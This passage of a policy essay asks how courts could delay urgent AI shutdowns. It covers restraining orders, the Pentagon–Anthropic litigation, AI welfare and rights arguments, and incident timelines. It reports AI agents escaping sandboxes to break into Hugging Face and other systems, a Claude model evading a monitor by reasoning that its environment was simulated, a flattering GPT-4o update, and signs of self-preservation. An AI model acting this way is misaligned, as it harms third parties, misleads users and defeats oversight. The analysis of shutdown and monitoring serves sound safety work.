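This exception would be of little use in an emergency. The developer would have to collect its evidence, find the judge and then agree a time with lawyers for the system it wanted to stop. The exception is also too narrow. A model might give a user accurate instructions for making a nerve agent because its training had failed to teach it to refuse. That would be extremely dangerous even if the model had broken no law and did not intend to hurt anyone. Dutton was giving his opinion on a hypothetical case, and he might have drafted a real order with more care.

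The mock trials show that trained lawyers can find it attractive to keep a computer running for now, even when they reject its claim to rights. The trials cannot show how often a real judge would agree. The people in the room had chosen to attend a session about intelligent machines, and the second event took place at an office of the Terasem Movement, which Rothblatt had co-founded. The story also favored BINA48, which was articulate, hard-working and apparently harmless, and nobody would have died if the judges had made the wrong decision.

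### How fast a court can bind an AI company

*Doe v. OpenAI*, a case in San Francisco, shows how quickly a judge can restrain an AI company. The plaintiff accused her former boyfriend of using ChatGPT to harass her. On April 8, 2026, a criminal court ordered his release from custody. She sued OpenAI on Thursday, April 9, and her lawyers applied on Friday for the temporary restraining order that kept him locked out of ChatGPT. Judge Harold Kahn granted it on Monday, April 13, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. He also gave OpenAI until April 17 to hand over the man's chat logs, as Bloomberg Government reported.

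The court therefore took four days, including a weekend, from the filing of the suit to bind OpenAI, one of the world's largest AI companies. OpenAI had notice throughout, and its lawyers had said they would appear. The plaintiff wanted an order even though the company had already suspended the user. By her account, OpenAI had banned him in August 2025 after its systems flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and had then reinstated him.

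Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) sets out the test that California judges apply. They consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how the harm to the plaintiff without an order compares with the harm to the defendant with one. A plaintiff who is strong on one factor can be weaker on the other. California's supreme court has held that a judge must grant a preliminary injunction if refusing it would greatly harm the plaintiff and granting it would do the defendants little harm. Doe's lawyers argued that OpenAI could do everything she asked without cost.

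Someone who wanted to keep a model running could use the same argument whenever the developer had no pressing reason to switch it off. In an emergency, the sliding scale would work against that plaintiff because granting the order would cause enormous harm. So *Doe* is good evidence of how fast a court can act, but not of how willing it would be to keep a dangerous system running. The Vermont judge who turned down Seth Brunell's request acted even faster.

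Four days is also longer than some AI incidents last. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If someone had sued at the start of that attack to keep the agents running, a court working at the pace of *Doe* would have ruled after the attack ended. An order already in force when the attack began could have covered all of it.

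### An order already in force

The most dangerous order is therefore one that a plaintiff obtains before anyone knows the model is dangerous, such as an injunction against retiring it. A hospital that has built its software around the model might seek one. If the judge asked what harm the order would do, as Tuitt asked the zoo, the developer could cite only financial harm, so the judge could sensibly grant the order. A personhood suit could have the same result if a judge treated it as Tuitt treated Happy's, but the hospital would have a much easier time because it would be suing over its own contract and patients.

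Developers usually announce a model's retirement in advance so that customers can switch to another model, which also gives plaintiffs time to sue. The Los Angeles Zoo gave four weeks' notice, and the group that objected did not try to file until the last few days. A business with a lawyer on retainer would probably file sooner.

A plaintiff could also create an opportunity to seek a temporary order by asking the developer to promise to keep the model running. In both of the New York cases, the plaintiffs first asked for a promise, and the refusal helped persuade the court that the matter was urgent. A developer cannot responsibly promise to keep a model running whatever happens, but a flat refusal might lead to an order. It would do better to offer to preserve the weights and to give notice of any retirement, except where safety requires an immediate shutdown.

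The judge might not trust the offer. OpenAI had this problem when IYO, a wearable technology maker, brought a trademark case against it over the name "io". OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would not use the name for its devices. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reported that at a hearing in April, Judge Trina Thompson called the company's attempt to postpone the matter "a red flag". She later forbade OpenAI from using the name.

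The trademark case also shows that a temporary order can last about ten months in a federal court. Rule 65's 14-day limit applies to orders issued without notice to the other side. Thompson granted a TRO against OpenAI in June 2025, an appeals court upheld it in December, and a preliminary injunction extended it on April 23, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

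The longer an order lasts, the more likely an emergency is to arise while it is in force. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2 percent chance per year of turning out to be so dangerous that its developer must shut it down at once, and that the risk is spread evenly over the year. An order as long as Happy's would have about a 0.8 percent chance of overlapping with the emergency, and a ten-month order about 1.7 percent. The risk for any one order is small, but it would matter more if such orders became common or if the possible harm were catastrophic.

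The wording of the order would matter at least as much as its duration. The draft that Happy's lawyers gave the judge would have barred the zoo only from moving her out of New York. It had no exception for emergencies but hardly needed one, since the zoo could still have moved her elsewhere in the state if her enclosure had caught fire.

BINA48's lawyers wanted a much broader order, one against disconnecting the computer or altering it in any way. Brunell also tried to stop OpenAI from altering its model. A ban on alterations might prevent a developer from retraining a model that had begun to help people build weapons, and perhaps from adding a filter to block the dangerous answers. If the order also banned disconnection, the developer would have to go back to the judge before repairing the model or turning it off.

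No court appears to have issued an order like this for an AI model. A developer that sees the risk could ask for an exception while the judge is still drafting the order, when there is time to think about it and the plaintiff has little reason to object. Unlike Dutton's exception, this one should let the developer shut the model down first and explain afterwards, perhaps within a day, if the developer keeps the weights. The hospital might reasonably worry that the developer would then call an ordinary retirement a safety measure. The judge could reduce that risk by requiring a senior employee to describe the danger under oath.

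## The view that court review of a shutdown is worth some delay

Some people want courts to be able to intervene in a shutdown even though they accept that a lawsuit could delay it. Most of them distrust the officials who would give the order. A few philosophers and legal scholars raise the possibility that an AI system has interests of its own, which would be a reason for someone to hear its side.

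### Officials with vague powers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who propose kill switches for AI have not made clear who could use one, what it would turn off or what would justify using it. To show the public fear surrounding these proposals, they cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half thought development should pause.

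In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier (2026) warns that such fears could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Officials who act that early are relying on a prediction, and outsiders would find it hard to show that they never believed it. But the best time to shut down a dangerous model is before it does any damage, so making officials wait for an actual emergency would defeat much of the purpose of a shutdown.

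Others make similar complaints about particular powers. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the federal cybersecurity agency far too free to decide what counts as a risk. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument about the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. He thinks the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent legal standard for using it. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) adds that officials could use their power to punish AI companies for their speech.

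Congress could answer part of this complaint by writing clearer laws, but someone, usually a judge, would still have to decide whether an official had obeyed them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

One federal judge has already found that officials unlawfully used a national-security power against an AI company. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses."

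According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that it had until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems. Or he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

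At 3:47 pm on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and the formal designation followed on March 3.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. One of them sends all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. The company challenged the government's other actions in a California trial court. It filed there on March 9, the same date that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives for the Washington petition.

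| Date in 2026 | Days after filing | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | 17 | California | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic, delayed by seven days |
| April 8 | 30 | Washington | Refusal to suspend the designation during the case |
| May 19 | 71 | Washington | Oral argument |
| August 27 | 171 | California | Final ruling for Anthropic on most claims |
| September 25 | 200 | Washington | Ruling for the Pentagon, 2-1 |

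In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In her August order, she noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In that memorandum, the government complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought it odd that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. Her ruling permanently blocked the designation, MeriTalk reported.

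The government argued that it had good reason to distrust Anthropic. According to Lawfare, it feared that the company had built undisclosed restrictions into its products. The D.C. Circuit majority found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the court noted that these restrictions had stopped government users' work more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what it needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

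The two courts drew different conclusions from overlapping facts. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin saw no sign of sabotage, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Washington judges treated such refusals as evidence of a risk that the law covered.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. CCIA, a technology trade association, has also criticised the ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply-chain risk" and leaves government contractors less sure of their position.

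Whether this was an abuse of power therefore depends on which court was right. That is awkward for anyone who wants judges to catch abuses, because a company with the same grievance could win or lose depending on which law the government used. But the litigation did expose a mistake in the Pentagon's original risk assessment, where the Pentagon assumed that Anthropic could use a back door to access its models after the government had installed them. By August the government had backed away from that claim, and Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Without a lawsuit, the Pentagon would have had little reason to correct the error.

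### How far the case carries over to a shutdown

The Pentagon wanted a model with fewer restrictions. It was not trying to protect the public from a dangerous one, and Claude kept running for Anthropic's other customers throughout. The case is good evidence that officials may use a security power for reasons other than security, but weaker evidence of how judges would treat a real emergency.

The appeals court's refusal in April to suspend the designation suggests that judges would defer more to the government in an emergency. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. If a developer asked a court to suspend an emergency shutdown order, the court would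 similarly weigh the developer's losses against the risk of deaths.

Anthropic's losses were significant, though. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A later victory in court may not bring back customers who left.

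Lin's injunction also shows how a judge can limit the side effects of an order. Lin (2026) wrote that it restored the situation as of February 27 but left the government free to do anything it could lawfully have done that day, such as switching suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. A judge could likewise cancel an unlawful shutdown order while leaving officials free to issue a lawful one.

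Even a fast court might be too slow to help a developer. Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic filed and took effect a week later, on day 24. The shutdown that followed the June directive ended completely after 19 days. If Anthropic had sued the day the directive came and the case had moved at the same pace, the models would have been back before the injunction took effect.

### Review before the shutdown or after it

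A hearing soon after a shutdown could expose a bad reason for it without prolonging the danger while lawyers argued. People who fear abuse of the shutdown power therefore do not always need a hearing beforehand.

The two courts also disagreed about timing. Lin ruled that the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process, entitled Anthropic to a chance to respond before the government acted. The Washington court thought it was enough that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. Both courts were discussing a chance to respond to the Pentagon, and neither said that a judge must approve such a decision in advance.

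Their disagreement may matter less in an emergency. Lin found that the government had not shown any urgency that would justify skipping the earlier step, so a court could rule differently when the danger is real. Under the law at issue in Washington, an agency must normally notify the supplier and consider its response before excluding it. But if the head of the agency decides that an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action, the agency may act first and hear the supplier "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

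Whether a court should review a shutdown before it happens depends on how likely the shutdown is to be a mistake and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the review takes equally long before or after the shutdown. Let *p* be the probability that the shutdown is a mistake, *C* the daily harm from keeping a harmless model off, and *D* the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model on. Reviewing first does less expected harm only if *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. Even if officials were wrong nine times out of ten, *C* would have to be more than a ninth of *D*. That is quite plausible if the supposed danger is that a model will refuse some military tasks, but hard to believe if the model is helping someone make a biological weapon.

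This calculation leaves out what an official can gain from a threat. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its contract terms, and a less stubborn company might have agreed. It would then have had no designation to challenge, and no judge would have examined the official's motives. If officials needed a judge's approval before acting, the threat would be less useful to them.

Another difficulty is that the official who wants to skip the hearing may also decide whether the matter is urgent. "As soon as practicable" sets no deadline, so an agency that thought the danger was continuing could keep postponing its explanation. A judge reviewing a shutdown afterwards should therefore ask whether there was time for a hearing beforehand, as well as whether the model was dangerous. The Pentagon would have struggled to show that there was no time, because it had been emailing Anthropic about the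 disputed terms since December 4, almost three months before it acted.

A sensible compromise would be to require court review before a shutdown when officials have known about the supposed danger for weeks, and to let them act first when the danger is new. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as a known weakness that suddenly becomes much easier to exploit. But this rule would have given Anthropic its hearing without delaying the response to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

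Officials may also need judges to carry out a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off electricity quickly to stop an escaped AI system. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. A judge available at short notice to hear a developer's objection could also order an uncooperative company to stop.

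### A hearing for the AI itself

Concern for AI systems is another reason for review, and it would apply even if every official were honest and competent. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that safety researchers confine, deceive, watch, alter and shut down AI systems, and that doing these things to people or animals would need a serious justification. Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer or have interests, but Long, Sebo and Sims think the possibility should be taken seriously.

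In "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?", Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims conclude that there is a "moderately strong tension" between keeping people safe from AI and treating AI systems well. They want researchers to look for measures that serve both aims and to prepare for the trade-offs that remain. Their conclusion gives some support to preserving a model's weights, but it falls far short of defending a right against emergency shutdown.

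In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue for AI rights on grounds that do not depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They consider future systems that are about as capable as people and pursue goals people do not share. They argue that humans and such systems would be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

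Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose changing these incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans and AI systems could then profit from trading with each other for a long time, and an attack would put those profits at risk. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to keep people safe, so their argument does not depend on that right or on a right to keep running.

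Their proposal would still make it much easier to sue over a shutdown. An AI system that could sue in its own name would not have needed Seth Brunell to speak for it in Vermont. It might claim that a shutdown broke a contract or damaged its property. Corporations can already make such claims, and judges do not usually let a corporation keep a dangerous factory open just because it can sue. An AI system with the same rights could get a hearing but would not be guaranteed an order in its favour.

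The proposal also depends on AI systems trusting people to respect their rights. If an official could call any shutdown an emergency and never have to justify it, a capable AI system would have little reason to trust the arrangement. Prompt review by a judge might make the arrangement more credible, but no one has tried to bargain with such a system, so whether this would work is hard to know.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, thinks giving AI systems rights would be a serious mistake. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. He also worries that users become attached to chatbots and feel sure the chatbots are conscious, whether or not they are. This could create strong public support for rights that the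 evidence does not justify.

Bengio argues against a broader right than Long, Sebo and Sims or Salib and Goldstein defend, but a narrower right could still have the effect he fears. If an AI system were entitled to a hearing before a shutdown, a judge might order the developer to keep it running until the hearing, as New York judges kept Happy and Tommy in the state. The system could also use the time to copy itself elsewhere or win over the public. His objection is therefore strong against a hearing in advance.

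The objection that delay is dangerous is much weaker against a hearing held after the shutdown, when the system can no longer copy itself or persuade anyone. The remaining danger is that the judge will wrongly order a restart. A judge could reduce that risk by letting the developer run the model only on isolated computers, or by keeping the model off and forbidding its deletion.

A later hearing would be worthless if the shutdown itself destroyed whatever mattered morally. Restarting from the weights may not restore the working memory of a particular conversation or task unless the developer has saved it. Someone might argue that the running process is what matters morally and that storing the weights does not preserve it. That argument would apply first to the ordinary operation of AI systems, where such processes end whenever a user finishes a conversation or an agent completes a task.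 Saving the records would be an easy precaution in the meantime.

A system that is switched off cannot answer questions, so a judge would need another way to learn what it wanted. Anthropic already promises to interview its models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express, though it does not promise to follow them. A developer could hold such an interview well before any emergency, and a court-appointed representative could rely on the record without asking anyone to turn a dangerous model back on.

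## How much delay an urgent shutdown can bear

Developers rarely stop a system the moment it becomes dangerous, even when no judge is involved. They have to notice the problem, find its cause, decide to act and track down every running copy. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, noticing the problem took the longest.

| Incident | Harm began | Developer noticed | Developer acted | Full stop |
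|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 19 | July 19, five and a half hours after the alert | In stages, July 23 to 29 |
| Claude models break into three organizations' systems | April 2026, for the earliest | July 23 to 24 | July 23 | The runs had already ended |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | After the event | The run had already ended |
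| A GPT-4o update flatters ChatGPT users | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | April 27 to 28 | About April 29 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11.

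OpenAI's security software raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, more than eight days after that first theft. The alert did not mention Hugging Face. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research computers. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, took full control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account. If staff had had to wait for a judge, even one who answered the same day, as a Vermont judge did for Seth Brunell, the agents would have had several more hours.

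OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because an attacker had used them. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on July 25, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

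The attack on Hugging Face ended well before OpenAI acted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

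METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13 and did not examine OpenAI's response, so the times of the alert and the shutdown come from OpenAI itself. OpenAI has a reason to present its response favorably because California is suing it over the incident. But people familiar with the investigation gave a similar account in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), saying that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after it was over.

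OpenAI also acknowledges in its report that it missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The first theft from Hugging Face happened 14 days later, which is the longest a TRO issued without notice can last unless a judge extends it.

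Stopping that run might not have prevented the theft, because the attack came from later runs that exploited a different flaw. Still, some of the delay that looks like slow detection came from staff who had seen part of the problem and judged that it could wait.

### Break-ins by Claude and a bad update to GPT-4o

Anthropic looked for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

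In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the January run had ended months before anyone learned of it, and a faster decision to shut it down would have made no difference.

One of the runs did much of its damage in about an hour. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package after roughly an hour, which is too little time for anyone to obtain or lift a court order.

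The GPT-4o update was a slower and more ordinary problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered ChatGPT's users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

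The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid breaking the service. This is evidence of how long a careful withdrawal takes when a company controls the whole system and nobody objects. A court order against altering the model, like the one Brunell wanted, would have blocked the quick change on Sunday.

### Comparing slow detection with slow courts

In the Hugging Face case, late detection caused a longer delay than a fast court would have. OpenAI lost eight days before the alert, while the San Francisco judge in *Doe v. OpenAI* took four days to issue a temporary restraining order. In the Claude cases, detection took months. A government that wanted to shorten incidents like these would gain more from better monitoring than from faster judges.

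But a lawsuit could not have delayed these shutdowns much. The break-ins happened during private tests, and no customer depended on the runs. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but some of its usual safeguards were switched off for the test. Shutting down a product with paying customers would give far more people a reason to sue.

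Developers are also trying to detect problems much faster. OpenAI is extending software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting any. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

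If OpenAI can pause a system within about an hour, waiting four days for a judge would make the response take almost a hundred times as long. The court would then cause most of the delay, whereas in July it would have caused only part of it.

It is too early to assume that detection will become that reliable. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents, the monitor caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A different set of monitors, which can block actions while a model is running, reliably caught the behavior.

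### A simple model of delay

The effect of a delay can be estimated from the harm a system does and the chance that it escapes. If the system does harm at a steady rate of *h* per hour, a delay of *d* hours adds *h* × *d* of harm. Suppose also that in each hour the system has a probability *p* of copying itself to computers its developer does not control. A shutdown still works after *d* hours only if the system has not copied itself during any of those hours, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*d*.

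The inputs in this table are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

| Delay | Harm at $1 million an hour | Chance a shutdown still works if *p* is 0.1% | Chance a shutdown still works if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $6 million | 99% | 94% |
| 3 days | $72 million | 93% | 48% |
| 14 days | $336 million | 71% | 3% |

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of a successful shutdown falls to half in 69 hours, less time than the court took in *Doe*. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the same drop takes about 29 days, roughly as long as a TRO issued without notice can last with one extension. Whether a court has time to hear both sides therefore depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure well.

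An escape would also do harm, *L*, so each hour of a short delay adds expected harm of about *h* + *pL*. If *p* is 0.1 percent and an escape would do $10 billion of damage, the risk of escape adds $10 million an hour, ten times the direct harm in the table. A system doing little visible damage may therefore still need to be shut down immediately.

The formula also shows that court delays matter more as detection improves. Suppose *p* is 1 percent and the developer needs 200 hours to notice the danger, about as long as OpenAI took after the first theft from Hugging Face. The chance that a shutdown works has already fallen to 13 percent, and four days in court reduce it to 5 percent. If the developer notices within an hour, the same four days reduce the chance from 99 percent to 38 percent.

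Real systems do not behave this steadily. METR found that the share of message-board agents attacking Hugging Face rose rapidly on July 11, from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI reported that agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Leaving the agents running for an extra day would have harmed Hugging Face far more on July 11 than on July 14, by which time it had locked them out.

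The chance of escape changes too. It is close to zero for a system that cannot reach its own weights, but it could rise sharply if the system steals an administrator's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and says Claude did not copy itself out in any of them. The flattering GPT-4o update presumably had no chance of escaping, so waiting would have harmed only its users in the meantime. A court could reasonably take a few days to decide about a system like that.

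The harm per hour should also be a net figure, because a shutdown can remove something useful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material as if Hugging Face were the attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Shutting down a model that many security teams relied on could slow their response to other attacks.

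A judge who needs more time can try to reduce *h* and *p* instead of choosing between a full shutdown and none. The developer might cut the model's internet access, limit the number of copies or serve only a few essential customers. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow models down as well as stop them. These measures would give the judge more time only if the developer could trust them, and OpenAI had wrongly believed that its agents were cut off from the internet.

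### Why deletion can usually wait

A model that has stopped running can no longer attack anyone or copy itself, so deleting its weights only prevents a later restart. The developer can usually prevent that for a few weeks by storing the weights securely. The shutdown can therefore happen immediately, and a court can take longer to decide whether the developer must restart the model, keep it in storage or destroy it.

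OpenAI handled its research models this way in July. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Because it kept the saved versions, nobody had to decide during the emergency whether the models should ever run again.

Storing the weights also lets investigators test the reasons for a shutdown. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way.

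If a judge had decided in July what should happen to the models, the judge would have relied on an explanation that Anthropic withdrew within weeks. Much better evidence was available by September, and Anthropic could not have produced some of it if it had deleted the weights.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models and of any models it uses significantly inside the company from now on. It says it made the promise to avoid closing any doors irreversibly, and calls it a "small and low-cost first step". Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

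The promise does not cover keeping old models running. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 3 remains available as an exception, partly because it is so popular, and that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models. The company says its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. An order to store a model burdens a developer very little, while an order to keep serving it could be expensive even if the model were harmless, so a court could more easily order storage.

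A similar promise from OpenAI might not have protected the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released that model and only a few employees used it for research, which may not count as significant internal use. Such a promise also would not protect the weights if the developer went out of business. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic should arrange for someone else to look after the weights if it ceases to exist. Until developers make such arrangements, a plaintiff who fears deletion has a sensible reason to ask a judge for a preservation order, and the developer has little reason to resist one.

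### When storage is not enough

The risk of theft that Haggstrom raised is usually much smaller than the risk of leaving a dangerous system on. Suppose, again for illustration, that thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of stealing the stored weights. The risk over a two-year lawsuit would be about 2 percent. A running system with a 1 percent chance of escaping each hour would pose about the same risk in two hours.

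The comparison changes if the developer's own security has failed. On July 19, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the service that held many of its secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. A developer in that position should not assume that a locked folder on the same network is safe. It might have to copy the weights to an offline device before it could promise a judge that they were secure. If it could not do that in time, and the model could help someone kill thousands of people, deletion would become urgent too.

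If a model has already been stolen, deleting the developer's copy would not affect the thief's, and it might deprive investigators of the best way to learn what the stolen model can do. A court order against the developer would not stop the thief from running the model either. Neither step would stop people from running a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. For these systems, an effective shutdown may no longer be possible by the time anyone thinks of going to court.

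Some plaintiffs would reject the distinction between shutdown and deletion. *On Deprecations*, an essay on the ethics of retiring AI models, argues that a released model and its users form larger systems. Ending the model's deployment breaks up those systems, and running it again later does not restore them, because "a relationship interrupted does not simply resume where it left off". On this view, shutting down a model causes much of the injury its lawyers wanted to prevent, even if the model is kept in storage.

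The essay places such losses on a scale from "a dream not remembered" to "a life lived and irreversibly lost". A released model is much closer to the second than a version that never left training. By that standard, OpenAI's research model, which only a few employees used, would have a weaker claim than Claude Opus 3 or GPT-4o, which the public used for months. The research model would also have been more urgent to stop.

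If the interruption itself does lasting damage, the only complete protection would be to keep the model running while the court decides. The judge would be asking other people to bear *h* + *pL* for every hour of the case, to protect relationships that might survive a few weeks' interruption anyway. That might be reasonable when a developer is retiring an old model to save money, but it would be very hard to justify while a model was breaking into other people's computers.

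## What courts did when officials ordered animals killed for public safety

Officials sometimes order an animal killed because it may spread disease, and its keepers sometimes sue to save it. These suits are probably the best available guide to how a judge would treat an urgent AI shutdown, because the judge must weigh an irreversible loss against a continuing danger to the public. In three well-known cases, from Canada, Wales and England, the officials eventually won and the animals died. Courts delayed the killing for about seven months in Canada and a week in Wales. The English case lasted four years, although judges seem to have blocked the killing for two days at most.

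### The ostriches

In December 2024, ostriches began to fall ill at Universal Ostrich Farms, a family business in Edgewood, British Columbia, that kept about 450 of them. Canadian law required the owners to report suspected avian flu, but they did not tell an inspector as 25 to 30 birds died over three weeks, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Universal Ostrich Farms Inc. v. Canadian Food Inspection Agency* (2025). The Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which handles outbreaks of animal disease, learned of the deaths from an anonymous caller on December 28.

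On December 31, an inspector ordered the farm to dispose of every ostrich by February 1. The order came 41 minutes after a positive laboratory result. The agency's policy was to kill all birds that might have been exposed, partly because an infected ostrich can look healthy while it spreads the virus. On January 10, the agency refused to spare part of the flock.

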